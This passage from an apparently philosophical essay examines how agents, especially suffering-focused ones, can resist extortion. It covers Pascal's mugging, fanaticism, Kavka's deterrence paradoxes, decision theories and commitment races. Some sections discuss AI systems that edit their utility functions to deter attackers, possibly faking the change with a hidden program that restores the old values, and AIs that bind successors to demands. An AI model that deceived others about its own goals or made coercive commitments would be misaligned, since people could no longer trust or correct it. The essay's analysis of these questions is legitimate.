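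The target must also work out which option has the lower total risk, and it may have almost no evidence for judging this. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar difficulty for agents who care above all about the probability of infinite value, since they might be unable to judge how their actions affect that probability. If a strict lexical target were nearly undecided, a slightly better argument for giving in could sway it, however much it would lose in lesser goods.

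### Letting the lexical target ignore small risks

Other defenders would let the target ignore sufficiently small risks. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) argues that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if agents disregard tiny chances of violating their duty. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) also argues that lexical theories can guide risky choices. According to Smith, it does so partly by leaving out very improbable outcomes.

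Smith points out that if we ignore outcomes below a probability threshold, the answer depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 5 million, a friend has a headache, and you have a pile of 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned. If "my friend is poisoned" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, and you must not hand over a pill. If each poisoned pill leads to a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and you may ignore them all. If each harmless pill also leads to a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold, leaving no basis for a decision. A target of extortion could justify ignoring any threat by listing enough different ways the threatener might carry it out.

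Smith's solution is to ignore risks that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining if it happened. If a sober driver with a working car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. If someone picks a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains one, nothing needs explaining, even if the pile is enormous.

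This would let the target ignore Pascal's mugger, because it would take a great deal of explaining if he really did come from the Seventh Dimension. It also helps with combinations of threats, because on Smith's account "A or B" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. A thousand implausible threats together therefore pose no greater risk than the most believable one among them.

But a sincere threatener could exploit this account with a lottery. Suppose a kidnapper who already has a hostage promises to draw one of 10 million tickets and torture the hostage if he draws number seven. Drawing that ticket would require no special explanation, so the target couldn't ignore the risk. If the target's priority were strict, it would give up any amount of lesser goods to prevent the draw, yet it would willingly drive to the pharmacy at the same risk of killing somebody.

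### When larger threats are less believable

Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres suggest a more general defence: lowering the probability as the stakes rise. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson first proposed this "leverage penalty" in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's original statement of the problem. On this view, the probability that you can decide the fate of N others should fall in proportion to N, because very few people can ever be in that position.

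If a threat against N people has probability k / N, the expected number of victims is k for any N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The probability has to fall at least this fast, though. If it is k / √N instead, a threat against 10^18 people is still a billion times as effective as a threat against one.

Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty might count against claims that are probable enough to take seriously. An astronomer who saw an asteroid heading for an inhabited planet would have to trust the telescope less if more people lived there. The penalty also doesn't protect a target who has strict lexical priorities and ignores the risk on the other side, because the mugger can avoid it by threatening just one person.

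In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His case relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, not on magic. Everyday actions have a minuscule chance of affecting that future, and the number of lives at stake is enormous. These numbers come from research rather than the stranger's claims, so doubting his honesty is not enough to dismiss his argument. A threatener could adapt the argument by threatening a minor nuisance with a remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

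Opposite possibilities would cancel these threats out only if they were equally likely. The nuisance might also prevent a catastrophe, and some other magical being might torture just as many people if Pascal does pay. But the mugger says that his word must count at least slightly in his favour, and a slight difference is enough. If the chance of torture is one in 10 quadrillion when Pascal refuses and 0.99 in 10 quadrillion when he pays, the mugger can make up for the near-cancellation by multiplying the number of victims by 100.

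Real threats also give the target a reason to think that paying will lead to more harm than refusing, because paying encourages more threats. If those later threats are likely to be just as large and more likely to be carried out, a mugger who threatens greater harm only strengthens the case for refusing.

### The price of not being fanatical

The remaining defences are to ignore tiny probabilities or to limit how much value is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawbacks of both with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. He then offers 100 years with a probability about 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

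A threatener could construct the same sequence with agony. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten years of agony seems worse than a certain year of it, and a slightly smaller chance of 100 years seems worse again. If each threat is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the target should give up more to avoid the last threat than to avoid a certain year of agony. A target that accepts transitivity can avoid this conclusion only by holding that, somewhere in the sequence, making the agony ten times as long doesn't outweigh a tiny reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". They find it especially implausible for suffering, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

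Ignoring probabilities below a threshold produces an extreme form of timidity. The target would rather face a risk of 10^80 victims with a probability just below the threshold than a risk of one victim with a probability just above it. The threshold also offers little protection against threateners with a little credibility. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a mugger whose threat has a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 can extract any finite concession from a target with unbounded values by naming a large enough number. A small increase in credibility could therefore take a mugger from having no leverage to being able to extract any finite concession.

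Limiting value makes choices depend on events that nobody can affect. With the bounded target from the table, a million days of agony in an otherwise untroubled world are as bad as losing 500,000 happy days. If the target learns that distant civilisations have already endured 9 million days of agony, another million are only as bad as losing about 9,100 happy days, so it would give up about a fifty-fifth as much to prevent them. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, raises the same objection to anyone who avoids fanaticism, with events in ancient Egypt as the example. He argues that such people must also turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank structurally identical choices inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

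Kowalczyk defends fanaticism in a narrower set of cases. Suppose a rescue boat can either reach an island with one person for certain or try for an island with four people, with a one-in-three chance of getting there. Nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 3 in 15 chance of rescue, while heading for the large one gives each a 4 in 15 chance. The large island therefore offers everyone a better chance, and it shouldn't matter who turns out to be where. The same reasoning applies however small the chance of success, as long as the large island has enough people on it.

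Kowalczyk nevertheless thinks it is often reasonable to hesitate about particular cases, because nobody can estimate tiny probabilities precisely. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be wrong by one in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so it is unclear whether donating is better than saving one person for certain. This defence is weaker against a mugger, who can multiply the number of lives by ten and raise the whole range above one. The defence works against him only if the probability might be so close to zero that no number he names would be enough.

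### Why fanaticism is hard to contain

Another drawback of accepting fanaticism is that it makes an unbounded linear target resemble a strict lexical one. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some modest assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. The argument also works for threats. For any nonzero probability and any finite concession, there is a finite amount of agony so large that the target would make the concession to avoid that chance of it. Endless agony is worse, so the target would also concede to avoid the same chance of endless agony. A mugger who threatens eternal torment therefore doesn't need to threaten more agony when the target doubts him more.

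Even people who think fanaticism is probably wrong may be vulnerable to these threats. Some philosophers believe we should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if every theory someone takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, and the person follows the theories whenever they all agree, the person's own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those theories is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too. A person who gave 99 per cent of the weight to the bounded view in the table and 1 per cent to the linear one would still hand over the wallet if the mugger threatened 100 times as many days of agony.

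Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this result as an objection to treating moral uncertainty this way. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. This protects someone whose favourite theory is bounded, but it leaves someone whose favourite theory is strictly lexical with no other theory to moderate it.

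## Why agents averse to causing suffering struggle to threaten back

Besides giving in or refusing, the target can make a counter-threat to harm the threatener in return. An agent that hates causing suffering seems badly placed to do this, because the threatener may doubt that the agent would carry it out.

### What a counter-threat does

Alice's button destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500 to press. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If Bob is certain to press his button whenever Alice presses hers, the two work like a single button that costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, assuming he can go into debt. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice five times as much, so the ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss and the ratio of harm to cost both fall to about a fifth of what they were.

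Before Bob had a button, Alice's threat was worth making if she thought the chance that he would pay was above one third. Now she must think it is above 71 per cent. If she threatens him anyway, the counter-threat makes refusing slightly worse for Bob, because he will lose another $1,000 if she presses her button.

Even a target that would probably not retaliate can deter some threateners. If Bob would retaliate with probability q, Alice expects to lose 500 + 2,000q by carrying out her threat. If she thinks he is as likely to pay as to refuse, she expects a net loss from making the threat when q is above 25 per cent.

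Counter-threats also help in Nash's bargaining model, in which Bob paid Alice $4,750 when only she could threaten. If Bob also commits to pressing his button, he pays $4,250, and if he had a button exactly like hers, he would pay nothing. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the correct moral view may make fewer threats, though they give no evidence that such people do. In this model, an agent that never threatens anyone pays the full $4,750 to each person in Alice's position and never collects anything from other people.

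### The argument that humane agents can't retaliate

The case against humane agents has four steps:

1. Retaliating would cause suffering.
2. A humane agent counts that suffering as bad, even if the threatener is the one who suffers.
3. By the time the agent would retaliate, the threatener has already carried out the threat, so retaliating can't prevent it.
4. The threatener can foresee all this, so the counter-threat doesn't deter it.

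Retaliation comes too late for selfish agents too. Once Alice has pressed her button, Bob has no money left and would have to go $1,000 into debt to punish her. Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that striking back would not serve even the interests of a country devastated by a nuclear attack. Ellsberg found that extortion has the same weakness.

Humane agents have a further reason not to retaliate, because they mind the harm it does to others. Suppose pressing the button would cost Bob $1,000 and Alice $2,000, and Bob would accept a loss of up to $1,500 for the satisfaction of revenge. If he cares only about his own money, he will press it. If he also minds each dollar Alice loses half as much as losing one himself, pressing it is as bad for him as losing $2,000, so he won't.

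Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a stronger version of the argument, about nuclear deterrence. According to this version, no truly moral person could understand what nuclear retaliation involves and still be willing to do it, because it would inflict enormous harm for no useful purpose.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a good agent could even intend to retaliate. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to strike back. A bluff would probably fail, because the rival might discover it through leaks or espionage. But striking back would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

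Kavka argues that forming the intention would nevertheless be right, because it would very likely prevent both the attack and the retaliation. Suppose that without a deterrent there is a 60 per cent chance of an attack that causes 1,000 units of suffering. With a deterrent, the chance is 5 per cent, but an attack would lead to retaliation that causes another 1,000 units. The intention reduces expected suffering from 600 units to 100, so an agent that cared only about preventing suffering should want to have it. Giving suffering more weight makes no difference, because the extra weight applies equally to both figures.

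On these numbers, the intention would reduce expected suffering even for retaliation up to 11 times as bad as the attack. Kavka's original paper covered only retaliation about as harmful as the offence or less harmful. The version in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* covers any case where a utilitarian assessment of the probabilities and harms would substantially favour having the intention.

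A rational and good agent apparently can't form this intention. Kavka calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To intend something rationally, one must see sufficient reason to do it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons not to. An agent that dismissed those reasons would not be good, and one that accepted them but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. The agent could solemnly promise itself to retaliate, but Kavka thinks it would only be trying to form the intention.

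This leads to another paradox, that a good agent might be right to corrupt itself. It could go through a re-education programme in the hope of coming to care more about retribution than about innocent lives. By the same reasoning, an already vengeful agent might be wrong to reform. A footnote gives a more direct example of the paradox, a case of extortion in which a villain threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself.

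Philosophers disagree about whether the agent is trapped. According to MacIntosh, David Gauthier's 1984 theory of rationality implied that carrying out an intention to retaliate can be rational if forming it advances one's aims. Gauthier's 1994 theory applied this to assurances, such as a promise to cooperate, but no longer to threats. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sides with Kavka against Gauthier's earlier position. Lewis adds that when an agent's aims are morally good and the stakes are high enough, it doesn't matter whether we ask what is rational or what is right. So if Gauthier's earlier theory were correct, an agent devoted to preventing suffering could carry out its counter-threat without being irrational or immoral.

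### Retaliation that hurts nobody

Kavka's nation is in an unusually difficult position because it can retaliate only by killing innocent people. Bob's button only makes Alice poorer. Other targets might wreck an unstaffed factory, seize a bank account or stop trading with the threatener, although an altruist may find it hard to withhold help from people who need it. A prior threat can also make a harmless penalty more legitimate. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein suggests that a parent may be allowed to deprive a child of something after a fair warning, even if doing so without warning would be wrong.

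A threatener can be deterred even if, by its values, no outcome is worse than having nothing it values. Alice is such a threatener, and Bob can deter her by threatening money she already has. A paperclip maximizer has no equivalent of torture, which was part of the reason for comparing its position to holding 100 hostages against 1, but it could be deterred in the same way. The target needs access to something the threatener values, however, and a distant threatener may be out of reach.

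Threats to destroy resources work best against threateners with resource-linear values, because a threatener satisfied with few resources would care little about losing the rest. Linear values therefore expose an agent to more threats, but they also make that agent easier to deter from threatening others.

A threatener might also protect its property by filling it with potential victims. If it can easily create simulated people, it could run some on every computer it owns, so that the target couldn't destroy the computers without killing those people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another possible trick. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could change its values so that it detests green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would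 still count as paperclips by its original values.

### When retaliation does some good

Retaliation can't undo the harm that prompted it, but it may prevent further harm. If Alice would have spent her last $2,000 on threatening someone else, destroying the money protects that person. Retaliation can also discourage other threateners. Suppose punishing a threatener would cause 10 units of suffering and a later threat would cause 1,000. The punishment would reduce expected suffering if it lowered the chance of the later threat by more than one percentage point.

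An agent that wanted to minimise suffering would then have good reason to retaliate when the time came, so it could sincerely intend to, and Kavka's paradox wouldn't arise. But this works only if the agent expects to face more threats and expects others to find out that it retaliated. Retaliating after the last threat anyone will ever make, or after a war that leaves nobody to deter, wouldn't prevent any future threats.

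An agent deciding whether to threaten back also has to weigh the risk of escalation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that a willingness to use counter-threats could lead to especially bad outcomes for both sides. Others may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for extortion, so an agent that builds weapons purely to deter threats may frighten its neighbours into building their own.

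### Making retaliation believable

If the agent would have no reason to retaliate later, it can try to remove the choice in advance. Thomas Schelling, whose work on strategy Kavka drew on, held that making a threat means committing oneself to a second move and giving up the freedom to do otherwise (summarised in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, 2018).

Kavka mentions two ways to do this without changing the agent's own values. The agent can hand control of retaliation to people who are eager to punish the offence, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Either might retaliate by mistake. In the example above, a 5 per cent chance of retaliating when no attack had occurred would raise expected suffering from 100 units to 150, which is still much less than the 600 expected without a deterrent. If the retaliation were 20 times as bad as the attack, with the same chance of a false alarm,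 expected suffering would be 2,050 units, and the agent would do better without a deterrent.

Anger may be a natural commitment device for people. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains the economist's idea that anger makes people punish cheats whatever the harm to themselves, even when they would calmly decide not to. The same psychology may apply to nuclear war. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017) argues that the human desire for revenge makes the threat of a second strike believable, even though the strike might achieve nothing.

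In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested whether threats make people more likely to punish. In one version of their game, the first player can take $7 and leave $13 for the second, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish the first by reducing both payoffs to zero. Someone who cared only about money would always accept. The experiment had 294 participants, and in half the sessions the second player could send a message before the first player chose.

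In this game and four others with different amounts, 66 per cent of first players shared after receiving a threat, compared with 46 per cent after any other message. When the first player grabbed anyway, second players who had made a threat punished 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had sent something else. People who already planned to punish may have been more likely to send threats, so the threats may not explain the whole difference. In a regression that controlled for individual differences, threats were still associated with more punishment.

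Without messages, second players in the experiment punished 65 per cent of grabs when punishing cost them $1, but only 8 per cent when it cost $5. If distress at another person's suffering deters people as a higher monetary cost does, those who dislike hurting others will punish less often. The experiment can't show how large this effect is, because the punishment took away money and caused no serious suffering.

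Vengefulness might nevertheless survive in the long run. Friedman and Singh (2008) modelled a population in which some people get satisfaction from revenge even when it leaves them worse off. In one of the model's two stable outcomes, only the non-vengeful survive and nobody gains from cooperating. In the other, both types survive and both gain from it. A humane minority might therefore benefit from living among people who are quicker to take revenge, as long as threateners can't tell the two groups apart.

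An artificial agent might be able to give itself a motive for revenge. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that AI systems will usually want to preserve their goals, but described an exception he credited to Carl Shulman. An AI could add a term to its utility function that values retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating also harms the AI, and then reveal the change to potential attackers. This resembles Kavka's self-corruption, except that the agent edits its values directly.

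Miller and colleagues point out that the change in values deters only agents who can observe and believe it. An AI would do even better by its original values if it could fake the change, so others have reason to suspect a trick, such as a hidden program that will later restore the old values. Making the AI reluctant to give in could also deter blackmailers, without requiring it to hurt anyone. A taste for revenge may also outlast the threats, which is a further drawback for an agent that wants less suffering.

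### Letting others do the punishing

Most people who receive threats don't need to retaliate because they can call the police. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* notes that making extortion a crime lowers the threatener's possible gain relative to its possible loss, and that this seems to work reasonably well given how much most people dislike risk.

Courts can also punish a threat that succeeds. Bob's button deters Alice only if she thinks he might refuse, because he won't press it if he pays and she leaves him alone. Suppose anyone who makes a threat has a 20 per cent chance of a $5,000 fine, whatever the victim does. The expected fine of $1,000 cancels out the $1,000 Alice hopes to get, so her threat isn't worth making even if Bob is certain to pay.

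Where there are no courts, potential targets could agree to defend one another. Suppose ten people each have a tenth as much money as Bob and have promised to punish anyone who threatens any of them. If Alice demands the same share from one of them as she did from Bob, she can gain only $100, but she still risks losing $2,000 in retaliation. This protects them only if the promise is reliable. Baumann warns that if the ten don't coordinate, Alice may be able to extort them one at a time without being punished.

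Strangers may also help punish extortion. Akerlof (2015), in *Anger and Enforcement*, observes that witnesses who get angry and punish rule-breakers often play a critical part in enforcement. But most people may not get angry about a threat to torture simulated minds if they doubt such minds can suffer. Baumann therefore thinks agents with unusual values have particular reason to encourage disapproval of extortion itself. People who disapproved of all extortion would punish such a threat even if they didn't care about its victims.

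These solutions depend on other people's willingness to contribute to enforcement. Everyone benefits when someone else punishes extortionists, so each may leave the work to others. Baumann expects those most vulnerable to extortion to contribute the most, since they have the most to gain. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups with different values would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A court would also have little power over a threatener in another galaxy.

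### Which suffering-focused views lack the option

Some suffering-focused views forbid retaliation that causes suffering, while others only treat the suffering as a reason against it. The table separates retaliation that causes suffering from retaliation that only destroys property.

| View | Retaliation that causes suffering | Retaliation that only destroys property |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total suffering | Allowed if it prevents more suffering than it causes | Allowed |
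| Give suffering a large but finite weight | Allowed if the benefits outweigh the suffering | Allowed |
| Give strict priority to preventing extreme suffering | Lesser suffering allowed if it reduces the risk of extreme suffering | Allowed |
| Never cause suffering, but intending or risking it may be acceptable | The agent may set up a deterrent but not knowingly use it | Allowed |
| Never cause, intend or knowingly risk suffering | Forbidden | Allowed if it carries no risk of hurting anyone |

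An agent that minimises suffering can threaten to retaliate harmfully, but it may struggle to make the threat believable because carrying it out would cause suffering. It would be willing to follow through if doing so deterred enough future threats. Otherwise, it would need a machine or an ally to retaliate for it, or a change in its own values. Classical utilitarians have the same difficulty because they also count the threatener's suffering as bad.

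Strict lexical priority can make an agent more willing to punish. If bankrupting or imprisoning an extortionist would slightly reduce the total risk of extreme suffering, a strictly lexical agent should do it, no matter how much milder suffering this caused. The agent would hesitate only if the retaliation might lead to extreme suffering.

An agent might instead accept an absolute ban on causing suffering. Kavka notes that a ban on certain acts needn't forbid forming an intention with only a small risk of leading to one. But he also describes an "Extreme Kantian", who must preserve their own virtue and never deliberately impose serious risks on innocent people. Such a person would reject both the intention and any attempt at self-corruption. Giving priority to suffering doesn't require this position, and someone who cared equally about happiness and suffering could hold it too.

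Threateners may not know which of these views a target holds. Miller and colleagues expect blackmailers to prefer victims whose personality makes them least inclined to take revenge when doing so would also hurt them. A group known for its compassion might therefore attract threats even if its principles allowed it to retaliate. A threatener who misjudged the group might discover the mistake only after carrying out the threat.

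## Whether a policy of refusing threats removes the problem

In 2010, Wei Dai suggested that threats of torture would work on a humane AI but not on a paperclip maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that ignoring all blackmail, while responding to offers that benefit both sides, seemed obviously right. He thought a wise humane AI would ignore threats of torture, just as a wise paperclip maximizer would ignore threats to destroy paperclips. If he is right, agents are easy to exploit because of how they make decisions, and they can fix this without changing their values. Dai thought this would be a great result, but that anyone who believed it had a large burden of proof.

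Alice's button shows why the advice might work. If Alice can tell in advance that Bob will refuse to pay, a threat would get her nothing and carrying it out would cost her $500, so she leaves him alone. However, Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure how to derive his rule, because it relied on unsolved parts of decision theory.

### A single threat under different decision theories

Suppose Alice is good at predicting what Bob will do. She has set her button to go off automatically unless he pays $1,000. Bob is sure that nobody will ever threaten him again, so he has no reason to protect his reputation.

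**Causal decision theory** recommends the act with the best expected effects. Bob can't change the prediction Alice has already made or the button she has set, so he pays $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000. Alice foresees this, so she threatens him. Her own decision theory also matters, because *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a purely causal agent might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat. If Alice had to press the button herself, she would have no reason to spend $500 on it after Bob refused, so he could ignore her.

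**Evidential decision theory** recommends the act with the best expected outcome when the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. If Bob decides how to respond before he knows whether Alice has threatened him, deciding to refuse is evidence that she predicted his refusal and left him alone. Once he has read her threat, refusing can no longer be evidence that she didn't make one, so he gives in.

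An evidential agent can also lose money to someone who makes no threat. Suppose Bob hears a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor then writes to him. She says she sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and Bob will pay her $1,000, or it has termites and he won't pay. If Bob is an evidential agent, he pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. If he is a causal agent, he keeps his money, because paying can't remove termites. The trick works whatever Bob wants to do with his money, which supports the view that some exploitability comes from the decision rule.

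Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. If Bob's policy is to pay, Alice will threaten him and he will lose $1,000. If his policy is to refuse, she will threaten him only when she mistakenly expects him to pay. If the chance of that mistake is 5 per cent, refusing costs him $500 on average, so he refuses even after she threatens him. If the chance is 20 per cent, refusing costs him $2,000 on average, so he pays. In general, he refuses only if the chance of a mistake is lower than the concession divided by the harm, which is 10 per cent here. His values therefore still matter, because they determine how bad the harm is compared with the concession.

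*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents a related theory, functional decision theory, in which an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. Under this theory too, Bob should refuse if Alice predicts him well enough.

Updateless reasoning might restrain threateners as well. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent could reason that, before it knew its position, it was as likely to receive threats as to make them. If it also thought that other agents' decisions were closely correlated with its own, it might decide never to extort anyone, even when it could profit.

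### Refusing to pay one dollar

Many philosophers find these recommendations hard to accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that a blackmailer knows of an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but occasionally makes mistakes, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz calls this "insane" because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

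Among people who have already received a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better, but over a lifetime, those with a reputation for refusing may do better because they receive fewer demands. A causal agent can also get this benefit. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that such an agent can commit to a policy in advance if it expects to need one. A causal Bob who knew that Alice was about to study him would pay for a device that prevented him from sending her money.

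Schwarz adds that an agent's values can protect it just as well. If a victim is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and expose the blackmailer than submit, then he prefers to refuse, and refusing is the right choice under causal decision theory. This counts against a sharp division between exploitable rules and harmless values, since changing either can make someone refuse who would otherwise have paid.

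Miller and colleagues propose a similar change for AI systems. An AI could publicly alter its utility function to put a large penalty on giving in to blackmail. Blackmailers who believed this would expect the AI to refuse even threats it thought were genuine, and would probably leave it alone. If Bob did the same, the penalty would have to outweigh $9,000, because refusing Alice costs him $9,000 more than paying her.

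A fixed penalty is enough for Bob because he has only $10,000 to lose. If an altruist's penalty for giving in were as bad as the torture of 9,000 people, a threatener could overcome it by threatening to torture 20,000. The altruist could make the penalty infinite, but would then have to avoid every payment that had any chance of counting as a concession to blackmail.

### Telling blackmail from business

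An AI that hates giving in to blackmail needs a definition of blackmail, and Miller and colleagues warn that this is difficult to provide. Suppose two agents will get $100 if they can agree on how to split it. One of them has changed its utility function so that receiving less than $80 would be terrible, which resembles blackmail. But another agent might reasonably insist on $50, and a barista refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AI might also want to bribe some enemies to become allies. A crude aversion to giving in could rule out all these deals.

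Contributors to the 2010 discussion met the same problem. One imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them and then offers to stop in exchange for something. The target should refuse if the AI tortured them to get this concession, but if it tortures them because it enjoys doing so, the offer is a trade that benefits both sides. Someone replied that the AI might have chosen to acquire this taste a billion years ago to have better blackmail material today. Another contributor observed that an offer to make 100 paperclips could equally be called a threat to make 900 fewer than one could have.

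How much these mistakes matter depends on the target's values. If a man's neighbour really does love loud music and he wrongly refuses to pay him to stop, he has to put up with some noise. A suffering-focused agent that wrongly refuses the torturer's offer leaves a billion beings in agony when it could have ended their suffering. It also receives more of these ambiguous offers than other targets. But if it accepts them too readily, it gives others a reason to start torturing.

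### When the threatener commits first

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that Alice will change her plans once she learns that Bob refuses threats. She might instead commit to threatening him before she finds out. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes agents who care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations. Two such agents therefore each want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw away their steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

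An agent can commit first without committing at an earlier time. Kokotajlo explains that the order depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses. Bob can act as if he had moved first by never finding out whether Alice has committed, and Alice can do the same by never finding out whether Bob refuses threats.

Better prediction may not resolve this. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and back down, but the target might just as plausibly foresee the threatener's commitment and give in. If only one agent can predict the other, the one that can't may even have the advantage, because it can commit knowing that the other will see the commitment.

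DiGiovanni argues that updateless decision theory doesn't end the race either. If two updateless agents each ignore the other's demands to protect their own bargaining power, they are effectively playing Chicken without being able to see each other. Suppose Alice can commit to threatening Bob and pressing the button if he refuses, whatever she later learns about him. As before, this is worthwhile for her if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three. Refusing is worthwhile for Bob if he thinks the chance that she has made such a commitment is less than 10 per cent. Both can hold these beliefs at once, and then she loses $500 and he loses everything. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are made with too much confidence.

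A commitment to punish bullies can also start a fight between two agents who both think they are being fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that define bullying differently. One uses Nash's solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which in simple cases gives both parties the same fraction of the maximum utility each could have received. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, Nash's solution gave the square-root bargainer about 33 and the linear one the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 38, which leaves each of them with 62 per cent of their maximum utility. If she has committed to fight for 38 and he has committed to fight anyone who demands more than 33, they will fight over about 5 units.

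An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger, in which two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either could verify what the other had done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument.

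### Executing a threat for an audience

A threatener may also carry out a threat against someone it knows will never pay. Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that this can make sense when other targets are watching. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty people like Bob, and one of them refuses. If she spends $500 to destroy that person's savings, she shows the other nineteen that she is serious and may collect $19,000 from them. Armstrong thinks such a threatener might actively want one target to resist, because carrying out one threat could get everyone else to pay in full.

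A haggler who wrecks a deal to prove a point gets no such benefit, because other people can respond by refusing to do business with him. They can't avoid an extortionist so easily. How well refusal works therefore depends on how many threateners and targets there are:

- **One threatener and one target.** Nobody else is watching, so the outcome depends on how credible the two find each other. Armstrong's example is the Cold War.
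- **One threatener and many targets.** Extortion is hard to resist, because punishing one target helps to persuade the others.
- **Many threateners and one target.** The target has a strong reason to refuse, even if refusing is expensive, because giving in would attract more threats. The threateners have no other targets to impress.
- **Many of both.** Threateners want to look serious and targets want to look stubborn, so an attack may have little to do with the particular victim. Several different patterns of behaviour could be stable.

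A lone altruist facing many potential extortionists is therefore in a fairly good position to refuse. Baumann adds that if several extortionists competed by making ever larger threats, the target couldn't satisfy them all, which would make refusing everyone more attractive.

A large movement of altruists facing one threatener is worse off. If the threatener tortures people because one member refused, every member counts this as a loss, whereas twenty selfish targets would each care only about their own savings. But demanding payment from the whole movement at once might not work as well, because each member would hope that the others would pay, and would worry that the threat would be carried out even if they paid, because someone else had refused.

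Threateners might punish agents for adopting a refusal policy. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that such a policy makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to discourage it. They would presumably do this by harming whatever the agent cares about most.

### What refusal costs different targets

Some threateners will carry out threats despite the policy, because they mispredict the target, want to test its resolve, committed themselves early, or have an audience. Let q be the chance that a threatener who would threaten a target known to give in would also threaten one known to refuse, and then carry out the threat. For each such threat, a target that refuses loses q times the threatened harm on average, while a target that gives in loses the concession.

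In a simple example, two targets each have 100 units of resources. One cares only about itself. The other is suffering-focused and can spare one person from agony with each unit, so it considers 1,000 new victims as bad as losing 1,000 units. A threatener demands 10 units from each and would keep its word if paid.

| Target and threat | Harm, in units | Average cost of refusing if q is 5% | Refusing is better than paying if q is |
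|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding, loss of all 100 units | 100 | 5 | Below 10% |
| Suffering-focused, loss of all 100 units | 100 | 5 | Below 10% |
| Self-regarding, 1,000 new victims | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Suffering-focused, 1,000 new victims | 1,000 | 50 | Below 1% |

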